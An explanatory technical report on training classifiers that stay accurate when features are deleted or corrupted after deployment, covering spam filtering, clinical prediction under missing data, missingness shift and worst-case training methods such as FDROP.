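# Training classifiers for features that are deleted or corrupted after deployment

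## What goes wrong when a classifier's inputs vanish or are tampered with after training?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or patients into those who have a disease and those who do not. A training algorithm learns the rule from examples whose correct categories are already known. Engineers can fill gaps and correct errors in those examples before training, but they have far less control over the inputs the classifier receives afterwards. A laboratory result may still be pending, a sensor may fail, or a spammer may reword a message to get past the filter. The classifier must then work with some of its inputs missing or corrupted, and a rule that performed well on complete records may do badly.

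*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) formalized this problem as a game between two players. One chooses a classifier, then the other, called the *adversary*, deletes the inputs whose loss would harm that classifier most. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) extended the game to include corrupted inputs. The adversary can represent a real person, broken equipment or bad luck.

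### Features, labels and scores

A *feature* is one measured input to a classifier. A spam filter may have one feature per word, holding either the number of times the word occurs or just 1 for present and 0 for absent. A diagnostic model's features include age, blood pressure and blood test results. The *label* is the right answer, written as +1 (spam, or disease) or −1 (legitimate, or healthy).

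Much of the theory concerns *linear classifiers*. A linear classifier has one number, a *weight*, for each feature, plus a constant. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds everything up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The predicted class is +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The method is simple and easy to interpret, and it takes little compute to run. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) gives the popular spam filter SpamAssassin as an example of its use.

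Multiplying the score by the true label gives the *margin*, which is positive when the decision is correct and grows as the score moves further onto the correct side of the threshold. Choosing the weights that make the fewest mistakes on the training examples is a hard combinatorial problem, so training algorithms often minimise the *hinge loss* instead. This is the amount by which the margin falls short of 1, or zero if it does not. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0, a margin of 0.2 gives 0.8 even though the decision is correct, and a margin of −0.5 gives 1.5. Every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so reducing the average hinge loss lowers an upper bound on the error rate. Support vector machines, a standard method for training linear classifiers, use this loss.

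Low training error suggests low error after deployment only if the later inputs resemble the training examples. The usual assumption is that both come from the same probability distribution, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, says this assumption often fails in deployment. Typical training methods also assume that every feature is present, as *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data* (2026) points out, although people leave survey questions blank and data get lost in transmission.

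*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways in which deployment data can come to differ from training data. The population may change, or something may damage the data on their way to the model. Feature deletion is a form of damage. The emails and patients still come from the *clean distribution*, that of complete, untampered inputs and their labels, but the classifier receives them only after the damage, in what one can call the *deployment distribution*.

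### A filter with opponents and a diagnosis without them

The first of the two cases that Dekel and colleagues use to motivate their work is a spam filter. Once it is running, senders try to write messages whose features look harmless. They can make many attempts, and language models have made rewording easy. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), from the email security vendor Barracuda, reports that attackers appear to be using AI to test which wordings get past defences, and shows two spam emails that seem to be reworded versions of each other. Useful words also drop out of spam even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. Globerson and Roweis give the example of "hurricane", which might mark spam very reliably while the training data are being collected but hardly appear later.

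The second case is a diagnostic model that no adversary is trying to defeat. Its builders carefully perform every test on every patient in the training set. In use, some results are missing because tests fail for technical reasons or because a patient's insurance doesn't cover them. A contaminated blood sample may also turn several results into noise while leaving the rest of the record intact.

Current clinical work describes a similar problem. Jin, Mazhude and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data*, note that a complete blood count takes about 30 minutes even at the highest urgency and a brain MRI takes 40 to 224 minutes, so a model that must make a prediction sooner has to do so without these results. Some tools, such as PREDICT v3, which estimates survival after breast cancer, give no estimate if certain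 features are missing. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* reports that this can affect roughly a quarter of patients in one dataset.

Training data can be incomplete too. *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* presents a model that predicts kidney damage in heart patients from eight features. All eight were available for 44.3% of patients at the site where the researchers developed the model, and for 16.4% at a second site. The records were therefore already incomplete in training, and much less complete in use.

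Dekel and colleagues argue that a classifier able to withstand an adversary will certainly cope with less deliberate damage. This is true in a narrow sense, because if the worst possible deletion of three features doesn't change a decision, no other deletion of three will. But that doesn't make such a classifier the best one for a hospital, where a missing value can itself be informative. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, stresses that doctors order laboratory tests because of symptoms, suspicion or earlier results. In intensive care, they measure blood lactate when they suspect circulatory failure or sepsis, so a missing lactate value is mild evidence that the patient looked well. A method that prepares only for the worst case does not use that evidence.

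### Deletion, corruption and silent zeros

*Feature deletion* replaces a feature's value with zero or a marker for "missing". *Feature corruption* replaces it with a false value, which may be random or chosen by an adversary. Globerson and Roweis observe that a lost feature may be known to be unavailable, or the system may receive a random value or a constant in its place. They use zero, as Dekel and colleagues do for deletion.

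Setting a deleted feature to zero is convenient because the feature then adds nothing to a linear score. Zero is also natural for word counts, since a message without the word has a count of zero. It suits medical measurements less well, because a blood pressure of zero is not a neutral default. However, one can rescale the feature so that zero stands for the average patient, and deletion then amounts to filling in the average.

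Corrupting a feature can do more harm than deleting it. Deleting a word only removes its contribution to the score, whereas a false value can add evidence for the wrong answer. For example, a spammer who pads a message with words typical of office correspondence corrupts features by raising counts that should be zero, which deletion cannot do.

In practice, it also matters a good deal whether a classifier's inputs show which values are missing. A *missingness indicator* is an extra input that records whether a feature was observed. Without it, a missing value may look exactly like a true zero. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes an example from a regional healthcare provider in the United States. Of 121,329 adults who took a COVID-19 test, the provider's records marked 40.5% as vaccinated, but public health data implied that between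 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. The most likely explanation is that many people were vaccinated at places such as pharmacies or stadiums, and the provider was never informed. A zero in the vaccination column could therefore mean "unvaccinated" or "no information". If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the column would suddenly change even though patients' health had not.

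All of this damage happens after training. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem with separate remedies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard terms. *Evasion* means altering the inputs of a finished classifier, as a spammer does by misspelling a telltale word. *Poisoning* means interfering with training, for instance by planting misleading examples. Poisoning is outside the subject of this report, as is the older research on learning from noisy training sets, which Dekel and colleagues call "entirely orthogonal" to their own.

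### Two filters with four words

The damage depends on the classifier as well as on the adversary. For example, suppose two spam filters use the same four features, each 1 if a certain suspicious word is present and 0 if absent. The first filter gives the words the weights (3, 1, 1, 1), and the second gives them (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). Both use the constant −2.5.

A spam message containing all four words scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 under either filter, so its margin is 3.5 and its hinge loss is zero. In ordinary training, this message therefore does not favor either set of weights. The spammer then removes words, starting with the one the filter weights most heavily.

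| Words removed | Score with uneven weights | Score with even weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 4 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

With two words gone, the uneven filter lets the message through, while the even one still catches it. The hinge loss is now 1.5 for the uneven filter and 0.5 for the even one. The uneven filter puts half of its total weight on one word, so the spammer only needs to find that word and one other.

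Even weights can cause errors. A legitimate message that contains two of the three lesser words scores −0.5 under the uneven filter, which correctly delivers it, but 0.5 under the even filter, which blocks it. If the first word really is a much better sign of spam than the others, spreading the weight discards some of that information.

*Regularisation*, a penalty or cap on the weights during training, influences how they are spread across features. Its usual purpose is to stop the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training set. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares, which discourages large weights but still allows one if a feature was useful enough in training. L∞ regularisation restricts only the largest absolute weight, which encourages the classifier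 to rely on many features.

The L1 sum is 6 for both filters. The sum of squares is 12 for the uneven weights and 9 for the even ones, while the largest weight is 3 for the uneven and 1.5 for the even. Dekel and colleagues choose L∞ regularisation, which penalises the largest weight, because it distinguishes uneven weights from even ones most sharply. They point out that if one feature equalled the correct label throughout the training set, L2 regularisation would probably put most of the weight on it, and the classifier would be nearly useless once that feature disappeared. Regularisation alone does not account for which features might go missing together, so both papers also train against the adversary's best move, a procedure called *worst-case training*.

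### Why the adversary needs a budget

In the last row of the table, both filters give the message a score of −2.5. They would give the same score to any other message stripped of all four words, spam or not, because only the constant is left. No choice of weights can help at that point. The best any classifier can do with an empty input is to predict the more common class every time.

The theory gives the adversary a *budget*, a limit on how much it may delete or corrupt in one input. Globerson and Roweis let the adversary delete at most K features from each message or image, and it may choose different features each time. Dekel and colleagues give every feature an importance value and limit the total value of the features the adversary removes. Limiting the number of features is the special case in which every value is 1.

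This choice can reverse the result. Suppose the first word has importance 3, the others have importance 1, and the budget is 3. The adversary can now remove either the first word alone or the other three together. Either deletion leaves the uneven filter with a score of 0.5, so it catches the message. The even filter's score falls to −1 when the adversary removes the three less important words, so the message gets through. Dekel and colleagues defend unequal values by arguing that people can protect the features they know to be important, for example by using a more fault-tolerant sensor for the central pixels of an image. That seems reasonable for equipment but less plausible for spam, where dropping a word takes the sender about the same effort however heavily the filter weighs it.

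For a spammer, the budget reflects a real limit, because a message that is too heavily disguised becomes unreadable to the people it is meant to fool, as Demontis and colleagues note. In a clinic, nothing enforces a limit, so the budget is a guess about how many results will be missing, and some patients will be missing more.

The adversary knows the classifier's weights and, within its budget, makes a fresh choice of which features to attack in each input. Vassilev and colleagues class full knowledge as a very strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case. A spammer who can only watch which messages arrive knows much less. Even against an adversary with a small budget, a defence is possible only if the remaining features still determine the label reasonably well, a property called *redundancy*. If a single word were all that separated spam from legitimate mail, an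 adversary who could delete one word would defeat every possible filter.

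## How does the deployment distribution come to differ from the training distribution?

Deleting features amounts to multiplying some of them by zero. Let x be the complete input, and let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be a *mask*, a list with one entry per feature, each either 0 or 1. The classifier receives

z = x ⊙ ξ

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A 1 in the mask keeps a feature and a 0 deletes it. For example, a spam message containing all four words from the earlier example is x = (1, 1, 1, 1). If the sender drops the first word, the mask is (0, 1, 1, 1), and so is the input that reaches the filter. Masks describe deletion but not corruption in general, since multiplying by 0 or 1 can't turn a zero into a one.

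The deployment distribution depends on the clean distribution P(x, y) of complete inputs and labels and on the rule that produces the masks. Zhou and colleagues define *missingness shift* as a change in this rule while the clean distribution stays the same. How much harm the shift does, and whether it can be corrected for, depends largely on what determines the mask.

### Random, data-dependent and adversarial masks

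In the simplest kind of mask, feature j disappears with a fixed probability mⱼ that does not depend on its value, the other features or the label. For example, a laboratory might drop one blood sample in fifty at random. Statisticians call such values *missing completely at random*.

Masks can also depend on the data. Stokes, Do and colleagues (2025) set out the standard distinction in *Domain Adaptation under MNAR Missingness*. Values are called *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on things the record still shows. A clinic that records every patient's age but scans only those over 60 produces gaps like this. Values are *missing not at random* if the chance also depends on something hidden, such as an unrecorded symptom that led a doctor to order a test. The hidden thing can be the missing value itself. For example, people with very high or very low incomes may leave a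 survey's income question blank.

When a feature's value affects whether it goes missing, the gap can reveal a lot about that value. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) gives an example in which the label equals a single feature, which is 0 or 1 equally often. If the feature goes missing exactly when it is 1, every gap means 1, and one can predict the label perfectly. If half the values go missing at random instead, the best guess for each gap is ½, and the average squared error is 1/8.

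An adversary chooses which features to delete after the classifier is trained, knowing the input, the true label and the classifier's weights. For a linear classifier, the most harmful choice is easy to compute. Feature j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the margin, so an adversary who may delete K features removes the K with the largest contributions. In a spam filter, these are the words that most strongly support the message's true label, whether that is spam or legitimate.

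In real data, the pattern of missing values often differs from place to place. Stokes and colleagues compared 57 features of intensive care patients in eICU, a database covering many US hospitals. About 18% of the values were missing in the South and 13% in the Northeast. More than 30 of the features had no missing values in the Northeast, compared with fewer than 5 in the South. They attributed this at least partly to differences in policy and procedure.

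### When the record shows which values are missing

Suppose the classifier receives the mask along with the input, as missingness indicators. Zhou and colleagues prove that missingness shift is then a case of *covariate shift*, provided the masks are random or depend only on features that are always observed. *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, or covariates, that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged. For example, a hospital might start to admit older patients, while a 70-year-old with given test results remains as likely to be ill as before.

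The proof is short. Write c for the features that are always observed. The probability of seeing the label y together with the input z and the mask ξ is

P(y, z, ξ) = P(ξ | c) × Σ P(x, y)

where the sum runs over all complete inputs x that match z on the features the mask kept. To get the probability of y given z and ξ, one divides this by the total of the same expression over all labels. The factor P(ξ | c) is then in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and it was the only part that differed between training and deployment. A patient with certain known results and certain gaps is therefore equally likely to be ill under either rule.

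So the ideal predictor stays the same. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, state this result for any masks that depend only on observed values in both training and deployment. Learning that predictor is hard because the best rule can differ for every mask, and 50 features allow 2⁵⁰ masks, more than a quadrillion. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* presents a method that learns approximations to all these rules jointly, since there are too many to learn one by one.

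When a model is too simple to represent the ideal predictor, its best fit depends on which inputs are common. Stokes and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, y = 0.2 + 0.2x − 0.5x² plus noise, which is the same in training and deployment. The best line has a slope of 0.2 if the training inputs are centred on 0, but −0.8 if the deployment inputs are centred on 1.

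The usual remedy is *importance weighting*, which multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of that input's probability in deployment to its probability in training. Examples that resemble the deployment data therefore count for more. Estimating the ratio requires no labels from deployment. However, the method requires that every input that can occur in deployment could also have occurred in training. A training set of complete records fails this condition when deployment records have gaps, and no weighting of complete records will produce an incomplete one. If engineers know the rule that will produce the masks, they can take the simpler approach of applying it to the training records and training on the result.

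Indicators don't help as much when the mask depends on something hidden. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 die. Doctors at the first hospital order a lactate test for patients who look ill, including 90 of those who die and 300 of the survivors. Of the 610 patients without a result, 10 die, or 1.6%. The second hospital tests everyone but loses 5% of the results at random, so about 10% of its patients without a result die. A missing result therefore goes with about six times the risk at the second hospital. Importance weighting can't correct for this, because it assumes that the risk for a given record is the same at both hospitals.

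Stokes and colleagues propose first estimating the missing values separately at each site, then reweighting. The reweighting is only as good as those estimates. When values go missing because of their own size, as with the incomes, nobody can recover the complete distribution without assuming something about its shape.

Rockenschaub and colleagues tested how much such shifts matter in simulations with 50 features and 100,000 training examples. They trained models on data with half the values missing and tested them with a quarter missing. When a feature's chance of being missing depended on its own value, the error of the predictor that was ideal for the training distribution rose only slightly. But one learned model, which filled in missing values and also received the mask as an input, did particularly badly when the features were weakly correlated. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026)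 makes the general point that the pattern of missing values carries extra information, but a change in that pattern can distort predictions enough to cancel the gain.

### When a missing value looks like a true zero

Without indicators, the proof fails even for random masks, because a zero can be either a true zero or a deleted value, and the proportion of each changes with the missing rate.

The vaccination records described earlier, in which the healthcare provider missed many vaccinations given elsewhere, are a case of this. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80 of every 100 patients are vaccinated, and that 2% of vaccinated and 10% of unvaccinated patients become seriously ill. If the records miss half the vaccinations, 60 patients are recorded as unvaccinated, but 40 of them are actually vaccinated, and the average risk among the 60 is 4.7%. Once a new intake form captures every vaccination,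 only the 20 unvaccinated patients are recorded as unvaccinated, and their risk is 10%. A model trained on the old records would predict less than half that risk for them.

Zhou and colleagues show that the damage can go well beyond the loss of information. They work with squared error and numerical labels, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. In one of their examples, with the constants chosen here for convenience, there are two features:

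x₂ = −3x₁ + u

y = 3x₁ + x₂ + v

Here x₁, u and v are independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1. In training both features are present, and the best predictor is 3x₁ + x₂, with an average squared error of 1. In deployment x₁ is always missing, and the model receives zero in its place.

| Prediction in deployment | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Old predictor, which now gives x₂ | 10 |
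| Always guess the mean, 0 | 2 |
| Best new predictor, 0.1x₂ | 1.9 |

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = u + v, so the label y does not depend on x₁ and has variance 2. But x₂ consists mostly of −3x₁, which the old predictor cancelled by adding 3x₁. When x₁ is deleted, the −3x₁ stays in the prediction, which is then off by 3x₁ + v, for an average squared error of 9 + 1 = 10. More extreme constants can make the old predictor arbitrarily many times worse than guessing the mean.

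Deleting x₁ removes evidence, as deleting a word did in the spam example, but it also brings back an error that x₁ had been correcting. Anyone who knew about the deletion in advance could easily fix this by dropping x₁ from the training data and refitting the model, which gives the best new predictor.

### Estimating how much more is missing

Knowing the missing rates would help correct for silent zeros, but the records from one site generally don't reveal them. For example, 25% of records would show a 1 if 25% of people had the feature and nothing was missing, or if 50% had it and half the entries were missing. The healthcare provider could estimate its missing rate only because it had regional vaccination figures. If the adults it tested were vaccinated at the regional rate, its records missed between 46% and 55% of vaccinations.

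Comparing two sites does reveal something. Suppose a share q of people truly have a nonzero value for some feature. If the training site misses a proportion m of these values, a share (1 − m)q of its records show one. If the new site misses a proportion m′, its share is (1 − m′)q. Dividing the second by the first removes the unknown q:

share of nonzero values at new site / share at training site = (1 − m′) / (1 − m)

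The ratio compares the rates at which values survive at the two sites, not the rates at which they go missing. If 40% of records at the training site show a 1 and 30% at the new site do, the ratio is 0.75. The missing rates might be 0% and 25%, or 50% and 62.5%, and we can't tell which from the data.

Zhou and colleagues prove that for random masks the ratio is enough. One way they use the ratio is to delete more values from the training records. With a ratio of 0.75, they delete a random quarter of the ones, which gives the records the same distribution as the new site's, and then train any model on them. This is exact only if the new site is missing at least as much of every feature as the training data, because deleted values can't be put back at random. Where the new site is missing less of a feature, they leave that feature alone and accept the mismatch.

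Their other adjustment works in both directions but only for linear regression. The best weights depend on two sets of averages: the products of features with one another, and the product of each feature with the label. Unlabelled records from the new site supply the products of features. The products with the label are harder, since the new site has no labels, but random deletion merely shrinks each of them in proportion. One can therefore take the average from the training site and multiply it by the ratio. In the example above, the average of x₂y is 1, the ratio for x₂ is 1 because nothing happens to it, and the average of x₂² is 10, so the new weight is 1/10. (The final formula in the paper has one minus the ratio where it should have the ratio, as the derivation in its appendix makes clear.)

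The formula works very well when the assumptions hold. In two artificial problems with two features each, the unadjusted linear model's error averaged 1.26 and 1.10 times that of guessing the mean. The formula cut this to 0.19 and 0.21, almost as low as the error of a model trained on labelled data from the new site. The gains were smaller when Zhou and colleagues took features from three public datasets and added artificial labels and deletions. In a set of bank marketing records, for example, the error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 when every feature was missing more often at the new site.

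Some models hardly needed adjustment. In one artificial problem, two features were copies of each other, and the copy that was usually present in training was usually missing in deployment. An unadjusted model built from decision trees did as well as one trained on the new site's labels, presumably because it had learned to use whichever copy was present.

### Two hospitals

Zhou and colleagues also tested their adjustments on real differences between two hospitals in the eICU database, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients. The task was to predict death within 48 hours, which occurred in about 10% of patients at each hospital. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

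| Linear model | Tested at Hospital 1 | Tested at Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the same hospital | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Trained at the other hospital, unadjusted | 0.593 | 0.576 |
| Adjusted by the formula | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Adjusted by further deletion | 0.555 | 0.511 |

Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but neither adjustment helped in either direction. The formula also roughly tripled the squared error.

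The adjustments assume that both hospitals draw patients from the same population and that values go missing at random, but neither seems likely here. For example, 14.1% of the records at Hospital 1 and 7.1% at Hospital 2 described the patient as African American. Under the method's assumptions, Hospital 2 failed to record the ethnicity of half its Black patients, but it far more probably treated fewer of them. Likewise, 19.4% of patients at one hospital and 31.5% at the other were in a neurological unit, a difference that missing data is unlikely to explain. Several features also had weights of opposite sign at the two hospitals. A systolic blood pressure below about 100 raised the predicted risk at one and lowered it at the other, though some of this may be chance because each hospital had fewer than 300 deaths.

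Zhou and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They suggest that the method suits a sudden change in record-keeping at a single institution, like the new intake form, but they had no dataset of that kind, so it has succeeded only on artificial deletions so far. Other methods have also done poorly on the same database. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study in which several leading techniques for handling distribution shift failed to improve predictions of death across eICU hospitals.

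In practice, a fall in the share of nonzero values looks the same whether the patients or the records have changed. Leest and colleagues try to separate the two causes by reproducing each on older labeled data. This generally improved their estimates of a model's performance, though the faults in their tests were simulated.

### When the mask depends on the classifier

All these methods aim at a deployment distribution that doesn't depend on the classifier. But an adversary chooses the mask by looking at the weights w, so the distribution of damaged inputs and labels is a function of w, which we can write as D(w).

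In the four-word spam example, the spammer can also evade a filter that has been adapted to earlier deletions. Suppose the original filter has weights (3, 1, 1, 1) and constant −2.5, and the spammer can delete two words from a message that contains all four. As before, deleting the first two leaves a score of −0.5, and the message gets through. The engineer notices that the first word has disappeared from spam and moves its weight to the other three, giving (0, 2, 2, 2). The new filter catches the spam that has been arriving, with a score of 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5. But the spammer can now restore the first word without raising the score and delete two of the others. The score is then 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the message gets through again.

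The engineer adapted correctly to D(w) for the old weights, but the new filter's data will come from D(w) for the new weights. Importance weighting has the same flaw, since it reweights the training data towards a distribution that changes once the new classifier is in use. Estimating the ratio of survival rates also has this flaw, because those rates are the spammer's response to the old filter. The engineer could collect more data and retrain, but the spammer could respond every time.

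Even with missingness indicators, the best predictor in training may not be the best in deployment. Rockenschaub and colleagues show that this can happen when masks in deployment depend on the label, and do so differently from those in training. An adversary deliberately makes masks depend on the label. In spam filtering, missingness indicators are hardly an option, because a filter can't tell a word that the sender removed from one that the sender never meant to use.

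A weaker version of this feedback can occur without an opponent. Rockenschaub and colleagues note that introducing a clinical model can change how and when staff collect data. For instance, if doctors order fewer tests for patients the model rates as low risk, the gaps in later records depend partly on the model.

D(w) changes with the weights, but the clean distribution and the adversary's rule for choosing deletions stay the same. Before releasing the filter, the engineer can therefore take any candidate weights, work out which features the adversary would delete from each clean training example, and measure the resulting loss. The even weights from the earlier example do better on this test because that filter still catches the message after any two deletions.

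## How can a linear classifier be trained against the worst deletion?

The adversary's best deletion is easy to find when the filter's weights are fixed. Finding good weights is harder, because changing them can also change which features the adversary deletes. To handle this, Globerson and Roweis rewrote the game as a single standard optimisation problem, which they named FDROP. Below, n is the number of training examples and d is the number of features.

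### The loss after K deletions

Take one training example with input x, label y and margin m = y(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum of the features. If the adversary deletes features whose contributions to the margin, y·wⱼ·xⱼ, add up to s, the hinge loss becomes

loss = [1 − m + s]₊

where [ ]₊ replaces a negative number by zero. The loss never falls when s rises, and deleting one feature doesn't change what another contributes, which is why removing the K largest contributions does the most harm. This saves a great deal of work. With 57 features and a budget of 10, there are about 43 billion possible deletions for each message, but sorting 57 numbers is enough to find the worst one.

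For the spam message with all four words and K = 2, s is 3 + 1 = 4 under the uneven filter and 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 under the even one. These values give the hinge losses of 1.5 and 0.5 found earlier.

Training adds up the losses over all examples, including legitimate mail. Suppose the training set consists of this spam message and the legitimate message from the earlier example, which contains two of the three lesser words. Deleting either word would only make the legitimate message look less like spam, so the adversary can't increase its loss.

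| Hinge loss | Uneven weights | Even weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, no deletions | 0 | 0 |
| Spam, worst single deletion | 0.5 | 0 |
| Spam, worst two deletions | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate message | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The uneven filter has the lower total loss without deletions (0.5 against 1.5) and with one deletion (1 against 1.5). With two deletions, both filters have a total loss of 2. No other linear filter can do better, because the adversary can make the spam identical to the legitimate message by deleting the first word and the lesser word that the legitimate message lacks. Any score that lowers the loss on one message then raises the loss on the other. In that case, the even filter is preferable if this kind of spam is more common than this kind of legitimate message.

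### Turning the game into one quadratic program

FDROP chooses the weights that minimise

½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + T × (sum of the worst-case losses)

The first term is L2 regularisation, and the constant T sets the weight of the losses relative to it. A standard support vector machine minimises the same expression with the ordinary hinge loss. The adversary can't delete the constant b, and the regularisation doesn't penalise it.

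For any fixed deletions, the hinge loss is a *convex* function of the weights, so any local minimum is also a global one. The maximum of several convex functions is convex, so the worst-case loss is convex too. But minimising it involves a maximisation inside the minimisation, which standard solvers don't accept. Globerson and Roweis remove the inner maximisation in two steps.

The first step is to let the adversary delete fractions of features, as long as the fractions add up to K. This doesn't make the adversary stronger. If it has deleted half of one feature and half of another, shifting the deletion towards the one with the larger contribution never lowers s, so there is always a best choice that consists of K whole features. Allowing fractions makes the adversary's problem a *linear program*, with a linear objective and linear constraints.

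The second step uses *duality*. A linear maximisation has a partner minimisation with the same optimal value, and here the partner is

s = smallest possible value of K·z + u₁ + … + u_d

subject to uⱼ ≥ 0 and z + uⱼ ≥ y·wⱼ·xⱼ for every feature j.

Each uⱼ is nonnegative, and z + uⱼ must be at least feature j's contribution, so the total, Kz plus the sum of the uⱼ, is never less than the sum of any K contributions. The total is smallest when z is the K-th largest contribution. For the uneven filter, z = 1 and uⱼ = 2 for the first word give 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, the same s as before.

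Now that the adversary's problem is a minimisation as well, a solver can choose the weights and the charges together. Writing ℓᵢ for the loss on example i, the full problem is to minimise

½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + T(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)

subject to these constraints for every example i and feature j:

- ℓᵢ ≥ 0
- ℓᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + K·zᵢ + uᵢ₁ + … + uᵢ_d
- uᵢⱼ ≥ 0
- zᵢ + uᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢ·wⱼ·xᵢⱼ

This is a quadratic program, because the objective contains squares and the constraints are linear. Solvers can find its global optimum in polynomial time.

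The optimization problem needs an extra variable for every feature of every example. With n examples and d features, the number of variables is therefore of order nd, compared with n + d for an ordinary support vector machine. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, that is about a million variables instead of 2,000. Globerson and Roweis considered problems of this size feasible because no constraint involves more than about d of the variables.

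FDROP's weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, as in an ordinary support vector machine, except that each input has K features' worth of deletions. Some of these deletions can be fractional when several choices are equally harmful. Under the even filter, for example, deleting any two of the four words does the same harm.

### Deleting the same features from every input

FDROP's adversary chooses separately for each input which features to delete, but a camera with dead pixels loses the same ones in every picture, and a hospital that stops offering a blood test loses that result for every patient. An adversary that must delete the same features from every input can do no more total harm than FDROP's, which could also make the same choice every time. Globerson and Roweis nevertheless found the restricted adversary harder to train against.

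The worst deletion is now harder to find because one choice affects every example and may hurt some while helping others. Suppose the adversary removes the first word and one lesser word from both messages in the table. If the legitimate message doesn't contain that lesser word, the uneven filter's total loss is 2. If it does, the loss on the spam is still 1.5, but the loss on the legitimate message drops to zero. We can't see this difference by sorting the contributions within the spam message.

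Allowing fractional deletions doesn't help either. The adversary would be maximising a sum of hinge losses, a convex function that can have many local maxima. Trying every set of K features is sure to find the worst deletion, but it is practical only when there are few sets. In the experiments, K often had to be about 10. An engineer facing dead sensors can still use FDROP as a cautious substitute, although it prepares for many deletions that will never happen.

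### Training on the worst deletion only

The quadratic program soon becomes too large. Teo, Globerson and colleagues, in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, estimate that it would have around 10 million variables for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. According to a chapter on FDROP in the book by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, each step of a typical solver needs memory proportional to (nd)² and time proportional to (nd)³.

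The faster version does without the extra variables. It relies on the fact that, at any given weights, only the worst deletion for each example matters, and sorting finds it in time proportional to d log d. The chapter describes one such algorithm, a *bundle method*, which repeats the following steps:

1. Delete the K largest contributions from each training example, using the current weights.
2. Compute the total loss on the damaged examples and its slope. These define a linear function of the weights that touches the true worst-case loss at the current weights and never rises above it anywhere else.
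3. Add this function to those from earlier rounds. The largest of them at each point is a lower bound on the true loss, and it gets tighter every round.
4. Choose the weights that minimise the regularisation term plus the lower bound. This is a small quadratic program with about one constraint per round.

The algorithm stops when the lower bound and the true value are close enough. It took at most a few hundred rounds, and the time and memory for each round grow in proportion to nd. Teo and colleagues could therefore train on 4,000 emails with 206,908 features, for which the original program would have had more than 800 million variables. They also let the adversary multiply word counts by a factor between two limits. Deletion is the special case with limits of 0 and 1.

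### Importance values and a growing margin

FDROP requires a margin of 1 whether the adversary has deleted K features or none. Dekel and colleagues instead require a larger margin when more of the input survives. Each feature j has an importance value vⱼ, and the adversary can delete features whose values total at most N. If the values of all the features sum to V, a total value of at least P = V − N always survives. When the surviving features have total value R, the required margin is R/P.

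For example, if each of the four words has a value of 1 and N is 2, then P is also 2. A complete message then needs a margin of 2, a message with one word deleted needs 1.5, and one with two deleted needs 1. The loss is the largest shortfall over all permitted deletions. On the spam message, it is again 1.5 for the uneven filter and 0.5 for the even one.

Dekel and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. It prepares the classifier for damage less severe than the worst case, and if features are redundant, more of them should provide more evidence. The rule is slightly odd for word counts, though, because an absent word counts as a surviving feature. A legitimate message containing none of the four words therefore also needs a margin of 2, and the constant has to supply all of it.

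Training minimises the average loss while capping every weight's absolute value at C, which is L∞ regularisation. The cap is a linear constraint, so this is a linear program. However, the program needs one constraint for every permitted deletion from every example, so the figure of 43 billion applies here too.

Dekel and colleagues shrink the program by replacing these constraints with the adversary's problem, which is to find the permitted deletion that leaves the largest shortfall for given weights. As in FDROP, they then allow fractional deletions and replace the adversary's problem with its dual. The resulting program has on the order of nd variables and constraints.

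If every importance value is 0 or 1 and the budget is a whole number, the smaller program is exact. With other values, an adversary that can delete parts of words can do more damage than a real one, which must delete whole words. Suppose the words have values 3, 1, 1 and 1 and the budget is 2. A real adversary can't delete the first word because its value exceeds the budget, but one that can delete parts of words can remove two thirds of it. The loss the smaller program computes can therefore be higher than the true worst-case loss, but never lower.

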